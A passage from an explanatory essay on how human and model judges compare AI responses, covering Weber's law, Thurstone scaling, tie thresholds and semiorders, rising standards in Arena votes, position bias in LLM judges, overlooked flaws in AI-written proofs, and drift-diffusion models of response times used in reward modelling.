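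Like a correlation, this measure falls when the answers differ less in quality, even if the scorers are no noisier. If quality and noise have equal variance, agreement is about 0.5, but it drops to 0.01 if the standard deviation of quality falls to a tenth of what it was. Two scorers can even give the same score nearly every time and still have no agreement by this measure. For example, if each gives a 5 to a random 95% of answers, their scores match at least 90% of the time, but only by chance.

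The low agreement on faithfulness therefore doesn't show whether these scorers would have noticed a large difference, or whether they would have noticed it as easily as in weaker answers. To find out, researchers would have to vary the overall quality of the answers while keeping the gap between them fixed, which requires a way to measure the gap.

### What would Weber's law measure?

Thurstone distinguished the psychophysical laws by the quantities each one connects. Weber's law connects a stimulus's physical magnitude with how often people confuse it with others. Fechner's law connects physical magnitude with position on the psychological scale. The law of comparative judgment connects position on that scale with how often people confuse stimuli. Weber's law could not hold for someone who never made a mistake, because such a person would have no just-noticeable difference (JND), though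 Fechner's law still could.

Weber's law predicts nothing about AI responses until someone chooses a magnitude to measure. Thurstone's scale doesn't provide one, because its unit is the noise in people's judgments. If every response has the same dispersion σ, a gap of 0.95σ produces 75% agreement anywhere on the scale, by construction.

A researcher could instead count something in each response, such as good points or errors. Under Weber's law, how easily people see a difference between two responses depends on the ratio of their counts, or equivalently the difference between the logarithms of those counts. The psychologist James McKeen Cattell proposed a milder rule, in which errors of observation grow with the square root of the magnitude. The table gives the difference on each scale, and a larger number means an easier comparison.

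| Comparison | Logarithms (Weber) | Square roots (Cattell) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 good points against 2 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 21 good points against 20 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 10 errors against 9 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 2 errors against 1 | 0.69 | 0.41 |

Both rules predict that one extra good point becomes harder to see as responses improve, and that one fewer error becomes easier to see. Even for a single pair of answers, the prediction can depend on whether one counts good points or errors. Suppose two answers each make 100 factual claims, and one gets 99 right while the other gets 98. Their counts of correct claims differ by 0.01 on the logarithmic scale, but their counts of errors differ by 0.69.

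Counting errors also causes a problem when a response has none, because zero has no logarithm. Taken literally, Weber's law would make one error infinitely easy to tell from none, but people often overlook single errors. The law describes how people compare magnitudes they can perceive, so it doesn't apply when a judge hasn't noticed the error.

### Equal win rates, unequal gaps

A constant win rate, like a falling one, could mislead a developer about quality gaps. Suppose each new version of a model beats the previous one in 71% of comparisons. Thurstone (1927) showed in *Equally Often Noticed Differences* that equal win rates like these imply equal improvements only if the dispersions are equal.

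In his example, three handwriting specimens, A, B and C, become more ambiguous as they get better. Let their dispersions be 1, 1.5 and 2.25, and put B one unit above A and C 1.5 units above B. If the fluctuations are independent, the comparison noise is

√(1² + 1.5²) = 1.80 for A and B,

√(1.5² + 2.25²) = 2.70 for B and C.

Dividing each gap by its noise gives 0.55 both times, so B beats A in 71% of comparisons and C beats B in 71%. But the gap between B and C is one and a half times as large. (The online text of the article has this ratio upside down.)

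Equal gaps in average quality can also produce unequal win rates. In another of Thurstone's illustrations, B and C are better than A by the same amount on average, but C is much more ambiguous. B might beat A in 90% or 95% of comparisons, and C in only 70% or 80%.

A Weber-like effect could occur even without a physical magnitude. If better responses were longer and more complicated, and judges' impressions of them varied more, the same quality gap would be harder to see at the top of the scale. But better responses might also be clearer, which would make the gap easier to see there, and Thurstone's theory is compatible with either outcome.

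Choices can reveal which is true, but only with many comparisons. In the handwriting example, C should beat A 84.5% of the time. A researcher who wrongly assumed equal dispersions would predict 86.6% from the two 71% results. Telling the two rates apart would take more than 1,100 comparisons of A and C, even if the other two win rates were known exactly.

### Choices between good options

Some of the best evidence on whether people become less sensitive to differences in value as value rises comes from choices between everyday things. *High-value decisions are fast and accurate, inconsistent with diminishing value sensitivity* (Shevlin, Smith and colleagues, 2022) tested the common belief that the difference between $11 and $12 feels smaller than the difference between $1 and $2. If the same is true of everyday things, people should choose less accurately when both options are good.

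In one study, 44 people rated snacks from 0 to 10 and then chose between pairs taken from the same third of the scale. In another, 50 people did the same with abstract images. In a third, 70 people learned how many points each of 12 colours was worth and then chose between groups of six coloured squares. Every group had a known value, so the researchers could match the low, middle and high levels in everything except average value. This avoids a weakness of ratings, where a step from 8 to 9 may not mean the same as a step from 2 to 3.

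A choice counted as accurate if the person picked the option with the higher rating or more points. For a given difference in value between the options, accuracy rose with their overall value for the images (p = 0.001) and the colours (p = 0.004), but not clearly for the snacks (p = 0.38). The increases are the opposite of what diminishing sensitivity would produce. Shevlin and colleagues didn't find the same effects in a further task with gambles whose outcomes were shown as numbers.

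Pirrone and Tsetsos (2022) offered another explanation in *On multiple sources of value sensitivity*. As Shevlin and colleagues describe it, people may try harder when the options are valuable, rather than see the differences between them better. Some of the original trials came in blocks of a single value level, which could have drawn attention to the level. In *Reply to Pirrone and Tsetsos* (2022), Shevlin and colleagues report a follow-up with the coloured squares in which every block mixed the levels. Its 52 participants were again more accurate at higher values (p = 0.027). Shevlin and colleagues also argue that the distinction hardly matters for predicting behaviour, since both explanations lead to the same choices.

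However, the advantage for high-value options does not seem to be general. Pirrone, Sala and Evans (2025), in *High-value decisions are made quickly, with no consistent effect on accuracy*, reanalysed 40 datasets, including those of Shevlin and colleagues. The table applies their results to a person who is right 75% of the time when the overall value of the pair is average. It shows that person's accuracy when the overall value rises by one standard deviation and the difference between the two options stays the same.

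| Type of choice | Datasets | Expected accuracy at the higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 7 | 70% |
| Numbers and gambles | 7 | 75% |
| Learned values | 5 | 75% |
| Preferences, often for food | 21 | 76% |

Only the decline for brightness, a physical magnitude, was statistically significant. People needed a larger difference to tell two bright lights apart than two dim ones, which is roughly consistent with Weber's law. For preferences, the 95% interval runs from about 74.5% to 76.5%, so any average effect is small. But accuracy rose significantly in five of the preference datasets and fell significantly in at least two.

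These results are evidence against a general rule that good options are harder to tell apart. They may not apply to AI responses, because someone choosing a snack usually knows what it tastes like, while a judge has to work out how good a response is. Most of the options in these experiments also had no hidden flaws, whereas a long answer can look excellent until the judge checks one of its claims and finds it wrong.

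### Flaws that judges overlook

Suppose two proofs are equally convincing, but one contains an error that invalidates it. A judge finds the error with probability q and picks the sound proof, or misses it and guesses. The probability of the right choice is

q + (1 − q)/2.

If a judge notices the deciding error with probability q = 0.3 and guesses otherwise, they choose correctly in 65% of comparisons. If the errors in better models' proofs are subtler, q falls and accuracy moves towards 50%, even though a single error still makes a proof worthless. The quality gap in Thurstone's sense is small here because it averages perceived quality and most judges perceive no difference, but the difference may be enormous to someone who relies on the proof.

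Whether extra votes help depends on which judges find the flaw and what the others do. The table compares one judge with the majority vote of nine.

| How judges behave | One judge is right | Majority of nine is right |
|---|---|---|
| Each judge independently finds the flaw 30% of the time | 65% | 83% |
| Every judge finds it in 30% of pairs, and none does in the rest | 65% | 65% |
| Each finds it 30% of the time, but those who miss it pick the flawed response 80% of the time | 44% | 36% |

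In the top row, the votes of judges who miss the flaw cancel out, so those who find it decide the result. In the middle row, each flaw is either obvious to every judge or missed by all of them, so a panel does no better than one person. In the bottom row, the flawed response appeals more to judges who miss the flaw, perhaps because it reads better or sounds more certain. With q at 0.3, extra votes make the panel less accurate once more than 71% of the judges who miss the flaw pick the flawed response.

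Counting votes also ignores what the successful judges found. If nine judges each have a 30% chance of finding the error, there is a 96% chance that at least one will find it, compared with an 83% chance that a majority vote will be correct. Asking judges to point out the error, and having someone check it, could therefore work better than counting votes. This assumes that an error is easier to confirm than to find, and that judges don't report too many false ones.

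Capable people do miss flaws in AI-written mathematics, but recent attempts to check it don't show how often. In the First Proof challenge, AI systems attempt problems from mathematicians' unpublished research. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026), the company initially thought its proof of one problem was probably correct, then changed its view after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that the proof was incorrect. This is a single case, and a company may judge its own model's work less strictly than others would.

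Scientific American reported that experts soon questioned some solutions that had at first seemed credible, and that proper vetting would take days. Nature reported that the organisers had 30 mathematicians vet the answers to ten problems in a second round. A judge who compares two responses in a few minutes is far less likely to find errors in solutions like these.

Graders also make mistakes on proofs outside research mathematics. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) reports a score of 90.4% for human graders on the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of graded AI-written proofs. If this score is their accuracy, they misjudge about one proof in ten. The score doesn't separate missed errors from sound proofs wrongly rejected.

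*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) suggests that an automatic grader may catch details that human experts overlook. Its main evidence is a correlation of 0.93 or more between automatic and human grades across 14 models. Because the correlation compares each model's average grade, it shows that the two methods rank models similarly, but not which method is right when they disagree about a particular proof.

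Outside mathematics, *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people evaluating AI responses had trouble noticing logical contradictions and subtle biases. Fluent, well-organised answers led them to fill in gaps or treat speculation as reasonable elaboration, and they often skimmed or looked for keywords. If this is common, the bottom row of the table may be more realistic than the top one. But the study doesn't measure how often judges miss flaws, or whether they miss more as responses improve.

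Researchers could plant errors to test directly whether quality gaps become harder to see as responses improve. They would insert the same kind of error into one of two copies of a response, using both weak and strong responses, and ask judges which copy is better and what is wrong with the other. Researchers could then tell from the explanations whether a judge found the error or guessed correctly.

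### Rising standards on Arena

Judges can also become more demanding without becoming better or worse at telling responses apart. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) looked for this in votes on Arena, where visitors can also reject both responses as bad. They kept only votes between models whose versions didn't change, such as dated releases and models with published weights. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

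The researchers estimated how the share of each type of vote changed over time within the same pair of models. The table shows these changes in percentage points.

| Outcome | Average | Monthly change, whole period | Monthly change, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | 17.1% | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One response wins | 63.9% | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | 66.7% | +0.13 | 0.00 |

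People increasingly rejected both responses, and these rejections replaced votes for one response rather than ties. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in mid-2023 and at least 50 in 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The stronger model's share of decisive votes fell during the first months, at one point to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level. From December 2023, it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level. Chen and colleagues note that the early votes were few and involved a small set of models. Only 8% of the votes date from 2023, so the flat result for 2024 is much more reliable than the earlier fall.

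A change in the judges could explain the rising rejections, but so could harder questions from visitors, changes in how companies ran the models, or changes to the website. Chen and colleagues tested these alternatives and found an increase of 1.30 points a month on easy, single-question English prompts, 1.16 points for models whose answers stayed about the same length, and 1.03 points within the periods between changes to the voting page. Some of the original 1.71-point increase may therefore have other causes, but most of it remained in each test. The data contain no prompts or responses, so the researchers relied on labels and other records to control for what people asked.

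The change also appears within individual voters. Among those active for at least a month, rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. Among people who voted on the same pair of models more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, though this estimate is less precise. The data identify voters by network address, so some of these voters may be several people. For each month later that newcomers arrived, the chance that their first recorded vote rejected both responses also rose by 1.25 points.

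Between May 2023 and August 2024, the models on Arena improved so much that an average one from the end of that period would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from the start. But the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site barely changed, from 19.4% to 20.6%. Seeing a strong model in the previous comparison didn't make a voter harsher in the next one, which suggests that standards adjust slowly, as people get used to better AI in general.

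None of this tests Weber's law. A test would compare sensitivity to the same quality gap at different levels of quality, whereas Chen and colleagues followed the same models over time. Comparing weak and strong pairs with the same Elo gap wouldn't help either, because Elo gaps are calculated from the votes themselves. In this study, a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64% whether the models are poor or excellent, with ties and rejections counting as half a win for each model.

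The stronger model's share provides some evidence about whether voters' sensitivity changed over time, because it should have moved towards 50% if they had become careless or less able to tell responses apart. The 95% interval for its total change in 2024 runs from −1.9 to +1.9 points, which still allows for a loss of sensitivity of about 12%. A stable share could also hide a larger loss if the comparisons that voters stopped deciding were the hardest ones, because the remaining comparisons would be easier.

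Chen and colleagues can't tell whether voters raised their standards or began examining responses more closely and finding more flaws. Closer examination should expose more flaws in the weaker model's responses and so raise the stronger model's share of decisive votes, but that share stayed flat. This fits higher standards slightly better, unless the change in which comparisons ended decisively happened to offset the increase.

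## What do judges do when they cannot tell which response is better?

A judge who can't decide between two responses calls a tie if the interface offers one, and otherwise guesses. A tie doesn't necessarily mean the responses are equally good, because judges call ties for different reasons. The judge may see no difference, as when two answers naming the capital of Peru differ by one unimportant word. The judge may see a clear difference but have no preference, as with a sonnet and a limerick they like equally. Or the judge may reject both responses, as when two programs crash and the judge doesn't care which is closer to working.

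Whether a judge rejects both responses depends on how good they are, not on the gap between them. Suppose a judge rejects a pair when both responses fall below some standard, and the perceived quality of each response varies independently with a dispersion of 1. Even with the quality gap (Δ) fixed at zero, the judge rejects the pair 71% of the time if both responses average one unit below the standard, but only 3% of the time if both average one unit above it.

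People may prefer one of two dishes and dislike both, so food researchers ask for a rating as well as a choice. In *Consumer Perceptions and Acceptability of Traditional Dishes Prepared with Provitamin A-Biofortified Maize*, tasters scored each dish on a five-point scale before comparing pairs. Arena's "both are bad" button, which visitors came to use more often, similarly gives information about absolute quality that ordinary choices can't provide.

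### Hearing a difference without having a preference

Jepsen and Jensen (2026), in *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, tested separately whether listeners could tell processed speech recordings apart and which they preferred. They ran 45 short recordings through four noise-removal systems and recruited 92 volunteers. In one task, the volunteers heard three clips, two of them identical, and picked the odd one out. In the other, they heard two clips and said which they would prefer for everyday listening, or that they had no preference.

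The volunteers found the odd clip in 70% of trials, against 33% expected from guessing, and stated a preference in 68%. The 70% includes lucky guesses. If listeners either hear a difference or guess, they heard one in only 55% of trials (0.55 + 0.45/3 = 0.70), compared with the 68% in which they stated a preference. Some of the preferences may therefore have had no audible basis. But finding the odd clip among three is harder than comparing two, so a listener can fail at it despite hearing some difference.

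The results also suggest that people can hear differences they don't care about. Listeners had the most trouble telling MambAttention from MeanFlow (56% correct), but they were least likely to state a preference between MeanFlow and StoRM (51%). However, each pair of systems was tested on a different selection of recordings, which could explain the mismatch.

The same odd-one-out test would be less useful for AI responses. Readers can compare two texts word by word, so the test would mostly show whether the texts are near-identical. A judge who spots a changed word may also still not know which version is better.

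### A threshold for ties

Thurstone's law has no place for ties, because the perceived difference is almost never exactly zero. A simple extension gives the judge an indifference threshold, τ. The judge calls a tie whenever the perceived difference is between −τ and τ, which happens with probability

P(tie) = Φ((τ − Δ) / σ_d) − Φ((−τ − Δ) / σ_d).

The table shows the results for a threshold of 0.3σ_d, where σ_d is the comparison noise.

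| Quality gap | Better response wins | Tie | Worse response wins | Better response's share of decisive votes | Better response's share if ties are not allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 24% | 38% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5σ_d | 58% | 21% | 21% | 73% | 69% |
| σ_d | 76% | 15% | 10% | 89% | 84% |
| 2σ_d | 96% | 3% | 1% | 99% | 98% |

Ties decline slowly as the gap between responses grows. When two responses are one just-noticeable difference (JND) apart, or 0.67σ_d, this judge still calls a tie 19% of the time. A tie is only 1.25 times as likely for equal responses as for responses one JND apart, so a single tie is weak evidence that two responses are equally good.

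Two older models add ties to the Bradley-Terry model. The Rao-Kupper model (1967) uses the same kind of threshold with logistic noise. If d is the difference between the two scores, then

P(1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d − τ)),

P(2 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(d + τ)),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The Davidson model (1970) has no threshold. It treats the tie as a third option, with

P(tie) = ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + ν),

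where ν sets how common ties are. It divides the remaining votes between the two responses in the usual Bradley-Terry odds.

The models differ in how discarding ties affects the results. Suppose both give 24% ties for equal responses, and one response would win 75% of the time if ties weren't allowed. Under Davidson's model, it also wins 75% of the decisive votes. Under Rao and Kupper's, it wins 79%, because the discarded votes were the least certain. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit would then overstate the score difference by about a fifth. The models also give different tie rates for easy pairs. At a gap of four JNDs, Rao and Kupper's predicts 1% ties and Davidson's predicts 6%.

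Developers don't have to discard ties. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of reward modelling that covers both models, among others.

### Ties that add up to a difference

A judge can call a tie between A and B and between B and C but still prefer C to A, which couldn't happen if a tie meant that two responses were equally good. Suppose each edit to a response improves it by 0.2 units, and a judge with no noise has a threshold of 0.3 units. The judge calls a tie between the original and the first edit, and between the first edit and the second. But the second edit is 0.4 units better than the original, so the judge prefers it.

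In 1956 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce called preferences of this kind a "semiorder", in which a person prefers one option to another only if it is better by more than a fixed threshold. His best-known example is a row of coffee cups, each with slightly more sugar than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but most people clearly prefer either the first cup or the last.

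Semiorders still limit which responses can tie. If a judge prefers A to B and B to C, then A and C are more than two thresholds apart, so no response can tie with both.

The chain is clear only if the threshold is large compared with the noise. If each edit improves the response by σ_d, a judge with a threshold of 3σ_d calls a tie 98% of the time between neighbours but only 2% of the time between versions five edits apart. With a threshold of 0.3σ_d, a judge calls a tie in fewer than a quarter of comparisons even when the responses are equal, so a researcher would need many votes to see the chain. A developer who compares each new version only with the previous one could still miss a gradual decline that a comparison with a much older version would reveal.

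### Preferences between identical samples

Food researchers have measured how often people report no preference between identical samples. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave more than 2,000 people pairs of samples that were meant to be identical. In the experiments with potato crisps, only about 30% chose "no preference" when the form offered that option once. Moving the option elsewhere on the form made no significant difference. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, also found that most people stated a preference between identical crisps, orange juices or biscuits. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, call this tendency well established.

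The people who stated preferences may have been reporting differences they tasted, since in Thurstone's model two identical crisps can taste different on a given occasion. In that model, a tie rate of 30% corresponds to a threshold of 0.39σ_d. But when Jeon and colleagues offered two or three "no preference" options instead of one, up to about 60% of people chose one of them, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.84σ_d, more than twice as high for the same kind of crisps. Korean participants also chose "no preference" less often than Americans.

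The threshold depends partly on the form and on the people filling it in. *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference tests* (Yoon, Kim and Lee, 2020) uses the term "preference bias" for people's tendency to state a preference instead of choosing "no preference". Tie rates for AI responses therefore aren't directly comparable between two interfaces, especially if one has a second button such as "both are bad".

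Researchers can correct for the bias by using the identical pair as a placebo. *Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes comparing the answers for a real pair with those for the placebo and counting only preferences above the placebo rate. Identical written responses make a poor placebo for human judges, who would notice that the texts are the same. Two separate responses from one model would be less obvious, but one may actually be better.

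### Do ties on Arena mean that two models are equal?

Two analyses of Arena votes seem to disagree. In one, Lee calculated a tie rate for each well-sampled pair of models and found a median of 11.4%. The median was 21.1% among pairs where the winner took at most 60% of decisive votes. Tie rate and margin had a correlation of −0.575, so ties tended to be more common between closely matched models.

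*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 106,000 individual votes on 55 models. The likelihood of a draw hardly depended on how close the two models' ratings were. Draws were less common, by 4% to 11%, only in the tenth of votes with the largest rating gaps. Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. They conclude that draws reflect the prompt more than whether the models are equally good.

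Some of the disagreement comes from the level of analysis. A correlation between averages can be strong even when the same relationship is weak in single votes, because averaging removes most of the randomness. The 90th percentile of 22.9% suggests that tie rates vary across Lee's pairs with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. If so, a correlation of −0.575 across pairs corresponds to only about −0.15 across single votes.

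The threshold model also predicts a weak relationship between rating gap and draws in single votes, because two responses may be much closer in quality, or much further apart, than their models' ratings are. If equal models draw 35% of the time, it predicts 34% draws for a 100-point Elo lead and 31% for a 191-point lead. So we would expect about the same flat result in Tang and colleagues' data even if every draw came from a small perceived difference.

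But averaging can't explain why the tie rate itself nearly halves in one analysis and barely moves in the other, because averaging doesn't change the underlying rates. The range of gaps probably matters, since the winner took 82% of decisive votes in Lee's median pair. Even so, the threshold model predicts a fall from 21% only to about 16% at that margin, not to 11.4%. (The 21% is based on just six pairs, so the discrepancy may not mean much.)

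The two analyses may also count different votes. Draws make up 30% to 40% of Tang and colleagues' data. In Chen and colleagues' Arena data, ties and "both are bad" votes together made up 36%, so Tang and colleagues probably counted "both are bad" votes as draws. Lee seems not to have, since his draw rate is lower. These votes depend on how good the responses are, so counting them as draws would make the link between draws and rating gaps look weaker.

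The results for easy and objective prompts are consistent with the idea that ties come from close responses. Almost any model can name the capital of Peru, so a strong model and a weak one will both answer that prompt well. Tang and colleagues measured how close the models were overall, not how close the two responses were. Their results are evidence against treating a draw as a sign that two models are equal, but they don't show whether the judge saw two equally good responses.

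Tang and colleagues also found that ignoring draws improved rating systems' predictions of later votes, including later draws, by an average of 0.5% to 3.0% in relative terms, depending on the system. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen votes made no difference. These results fit the threshold model, in which a draw provides little evidence of whether two models are equal or 191 points apart.

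Lee concludes instead that counting ties makes differences harder to detect. When he counted each tie as half a vote for each model, the margin at the 10th percentile fell from 13.3 to 10.5 percentage points, and the number of votes needed rose from 186 to 300. But his formula treats every vote as a win or a loss, which overstates the variance when some votes are ties. A tie rate of about 21% would produce this fall in the margin, and at that rate the correct number is about 235 votes. Of these, 186 are decisive, the same number as before, so the ties take up judges' time but don't make the difference harder to detect.

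### Forced choice

Some interfaces don't allow ties, so a judge who can't decide has to guess. These guesses may still be better than chance, since Peirce and Jastrow were right well over half the time when they felt no confidence. In the threshold model, the advantage over chance is small. If the gap is 0.2σ_d and the threshold is 0.3σ_d, a judge picks the better response 51.5% of the time in cases they would otherwise call ties, compared with 60% in all other cases.

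When judges must pick a response, their guesses are mixed in with their real preferences, which makes a gap harder to detect. Detecting this gap with 80% power takes about 310 forced choices, but only about 260 votes (including ties) when judges can call a tie, because the researcher can leave the guesses out. Jepsen and Jensen cite earlier work on sound quality in which a tie option also tended to make results more precise. The advantage depends on judges using the option honestly, since the researcher loses real preferences if they call ties to save effort.

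Guesses are also vulnerable to irrelevant influences, such as which response comes first. Let b be a constant advantage for the first position. The probability of choosing the first response is then

P = Φ((Δ + b) / σ_d),

where Δ is positive if the first response is better. The table shows how often a judge with b = 0.3σ_d picks the better response.

| Quality gap | Better response shown first | Better response shown second |
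|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ_d | 66% | 42% |
| 0.5σ_d | 79% | 58% |
| σ_d | 90% | 76% |
| 2σ_d | 99% | 96% |

The same bias changes the result by 23 percentage points on the closest pair and by about 3 on the easiest. Even a bias of b = 0.05σ_d gives the first of two equal responses 52% of the votes, a preference about as large as the one for overused words that Juzek and Ward were trying to detect.

### Position bias in model judges and people

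As expected, *AudioJudge* (2025) reports that a model judge's position bias grew as the difference in quality between two speech clips narrowed. A constant underlying preference for a position, b, would have the same effect, so this result doesn't show that the preference changed.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six model judges compare pairs of human-written texts in both orders. On school texts, GPT-5.4-mini chose the same text both times in 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most widely separated quarter. When its choice changed with the order, it favoured the first text 97% of the time on school texts but only 3% of the time on student essays, so the direction of the bias depended on the task as well as the model.

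Brocai and Becker count a pair as a tie if the judge's choice changes when the order of the texts is swapped, which is common practice. This turns position bias into an indifference threshold, because a judge with no noise and a constant bias b picks the same text in both orders only if the gap between the texts is larger than b. Their results also contain the semiorder pattern of two ties and one preference in 4% to 29% of all groups of three, depending on the judge and the texts. No group formed a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

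Researchers can also give model judges the identical-sample test. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) asked three models to compare 4,000 responses with identical copies. DeepSeek called a tie in 95.8% of cases and Qwen in 99.6%, but Nemotron called one in only 42.3% and otherwise mostly chose the response shown first.

DeepSeek and Qwen had a position bias despite their near-perfect scores. Gondara and colleagues also showed each judge 500 pairs in both orders and recorded its verdicts on a scale from −2 to +2. If q is the preference for a response and b the preference for the first position, the two verdicts are q + b and −q + b, so their average is b. The average was +0.89 for Nemotron, which favoured the first position, and −0.33 for both DeepSeek and Qwen, which favoured the second. A model can presumably recognise identical texts and call a tie without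 weighing their quality, so a test that uses identical texts can miss a bias that affects close pairs.

Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results stops either response from benefiting, but it doesn't undo all the damage. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, show that a biased judge still appears less sensitive to quality than it is. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good responses with probability p, and let D = 2p − 1. With logistic noise, a small quality gap changes the choice probability in proportion to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. Compared with an unbiased judge, the averaged choices respond to quality by a factor of

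4p(1 − p) = 1 − D².

If p is 90%, D is 0.8 and the judge appears only 36% as sensitive as it really is. In a test on 15 model judges, the measured loss closely matched this formula, with a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. A researcher who sees only the averaged choices could mistake a strong position bias for an inability to tell responses apart.

People seem to have much less position bias than LLM judges on average. In the data for *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), where the order was random, people chose the second response almost exactly half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it over 60% of the time. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that people mildly preferred responses further to the right, but its simulated raters ranked the first of four responses best in 44.9% of trials and the last in 7.2%.

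Individual judges can be biased even when the average is near 50%, because people who favour the left cancel out people who favour the right. These averages also include easy pairs, on which a bias hardly shows. To measure one person's bias, b, a researcher would have to show that person many close pairs in both orders.

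## Do close comparisons take longer, and do they tire the judge?

Close comparisons probably take a little longer to decide, but reading two responses takes so much time that the difference is hard to see. There is much less evidence on whether close comparisons also tire the judge. Thurstone's law can't be used to answer either question, because it doesn't include how long a comparison takes.

### Evidence that builds up over time

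The drift-diffusion model, a standard model of choice in psychology, treats a comparison as a process. The judge gathers evidence in small, noisy steps, some favouring one response and some the other. The running total, X, starts at zero and changes according to

dX = v dt + dW.

The drift, v, is the average rate at which the evidence favours the better response, so it corresponds to the quality gap (Δ). The noise, dW, has a variance of 1 per unit of time. The judge picks the better response if X reaches an upper bound, +a, and the worse one if X reaches a lower bound, −a. A judge with wider bounds requires more evidence before choosing. *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making* describes the process as the continuous limit of a random walk.

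Two short arguments about averages give the model's predictions. The quantity e^(−2vX) keeps an average of 1 throughout, because the drift lowers it as fast as the noise raises it. When the judge stops, it equals e^(−2av) with probability P, the probability of picking the better response, and e^(2av) otherwise. Therefore

P·e^(−2av) + (1 − P)·e^(2av) = 1,

and solving for P gives

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av)).

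The evidence also grows by v per unit of time on average. Its average at the moment of choice, a(2P − 1), must therefore equal v times the mean decision time. Since 2P − 1 is the hyperbolic tangent of av,

mean decision time = (a/v)·tanh(av).

The table shows both results for a bound of 1.5.

| Drift | Better response chosen | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.25 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 2.23 |
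| 0.37 (one JND) | 75% | 2.05 |
| 1 | 95% | 1.36 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 0.75 |

Closer pairs take longer to judge, but the average time levels off as the difference approaches zero. An equal pair produces no drift, yet noise alone eventually carries X to a bound, after 2.25 time units on average. That is only 10% longer than for a pair one just-noticeable difference (JND) apart. Decision time is therefore more useful for telling clear pairs from close ones than for measuring how close a close pair is.

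The formula for P is the Bradley-Terry model with a score difference of 2av. Doubling the bound doubles this difference, so it depends on the judge's caution as well as on the responses. If the judge stops after a fixed time t instead of at a bound, X is normally distributed with mean vt and standard deviation √t. The probability of picking the better response is then Φ(v√t), which is Thurstone's equation. Spending four times as long on the comparison halves the noise relative to the gap.

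In the basic model, a given judge's choice on a given pair is independent of how long it takes, so a quick choice is as likely to be right as a slow one. People don't always behave like this. *Neurobiological Models of Two-Choice Decision Making* explains that errors become slower than correct choices if the drift varies from trial to trial. Errors are sometimes faster instead, which psychologists explain by letting the evidence start nearer one bound than the other. A judge who leans towards the left-hand response before reading either would start nearer the bound for that response.

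### What times add to choices

Choices alone can't show whether the quality gap is large or the judge is cautious, because both raise av, the product of the bound and the drift. Suppose one judge has a drift of 0.5 and a bound of 1.5, while a less cautious judge has a drift of 0.75 and a bound of 1. Both pick the better response 82% of the time, but the first takes 1.91 units of time on average and the second takes 0.85.

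Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) use this difference in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*. They score each choice as +1 or −1 and divide the average choice by the average time. In the drift-diffusion model this ratio equals v/a. Choices alone give av, so the two together give v and a separately. They applied the method to people choosing between money now and more money later. After training on 100 of a person's choices, it mispredicted an average of 6% of another 40, and using response times made the predictions more accurate.

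Decision times can also show how strongly people disagree. Suppose 70% of a group slightly prefer A, with a drift of 0.3, while the other 30% strongly prefer B, with a drift of 1. With a bound of 1.5, A wins 51% of the choices even though the average drift favours B. People who prefer B take 1.36 time units on average to decide, while those who prefer A take 2.11.

In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), Echenique, Fallah and colleagues use response times to estimate a group's average preference when each person is anonymous and may judge only one pair. Their method gives quick choices more weight. They tested it on simulated data and on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between $10 after a delay and a smaller amount, up to $9.50, today. They compared the estimated weights on money and delay with the average of individual estimates. With 5,000 choices,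 the angle between the two was about 3.6 degrees, against about 6.5 for a Bradley-Terry model without response times (a cosine similarity of about 0.998, against 0.993 to 0.994).

The money choices suit the model much better than AI responses would, since each option is just an amount and a date. The method also assumes everyone has the same bound. If some judges are hastier than others, their quick choices look like strong preferences. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between judges and over time.

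### Response times on AI responses

Echenique and colleagues write that standard preference datasets for language models don't yet record response times, but MultiPref does. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used MultiPref to test whether response times help to train a reward model. Its method sorts comparisons by response time and trains the model to give larger score differences to the quicker ones. It sorts only within groups, such as one judge's comparisons, because some judges are faster than others at everything.

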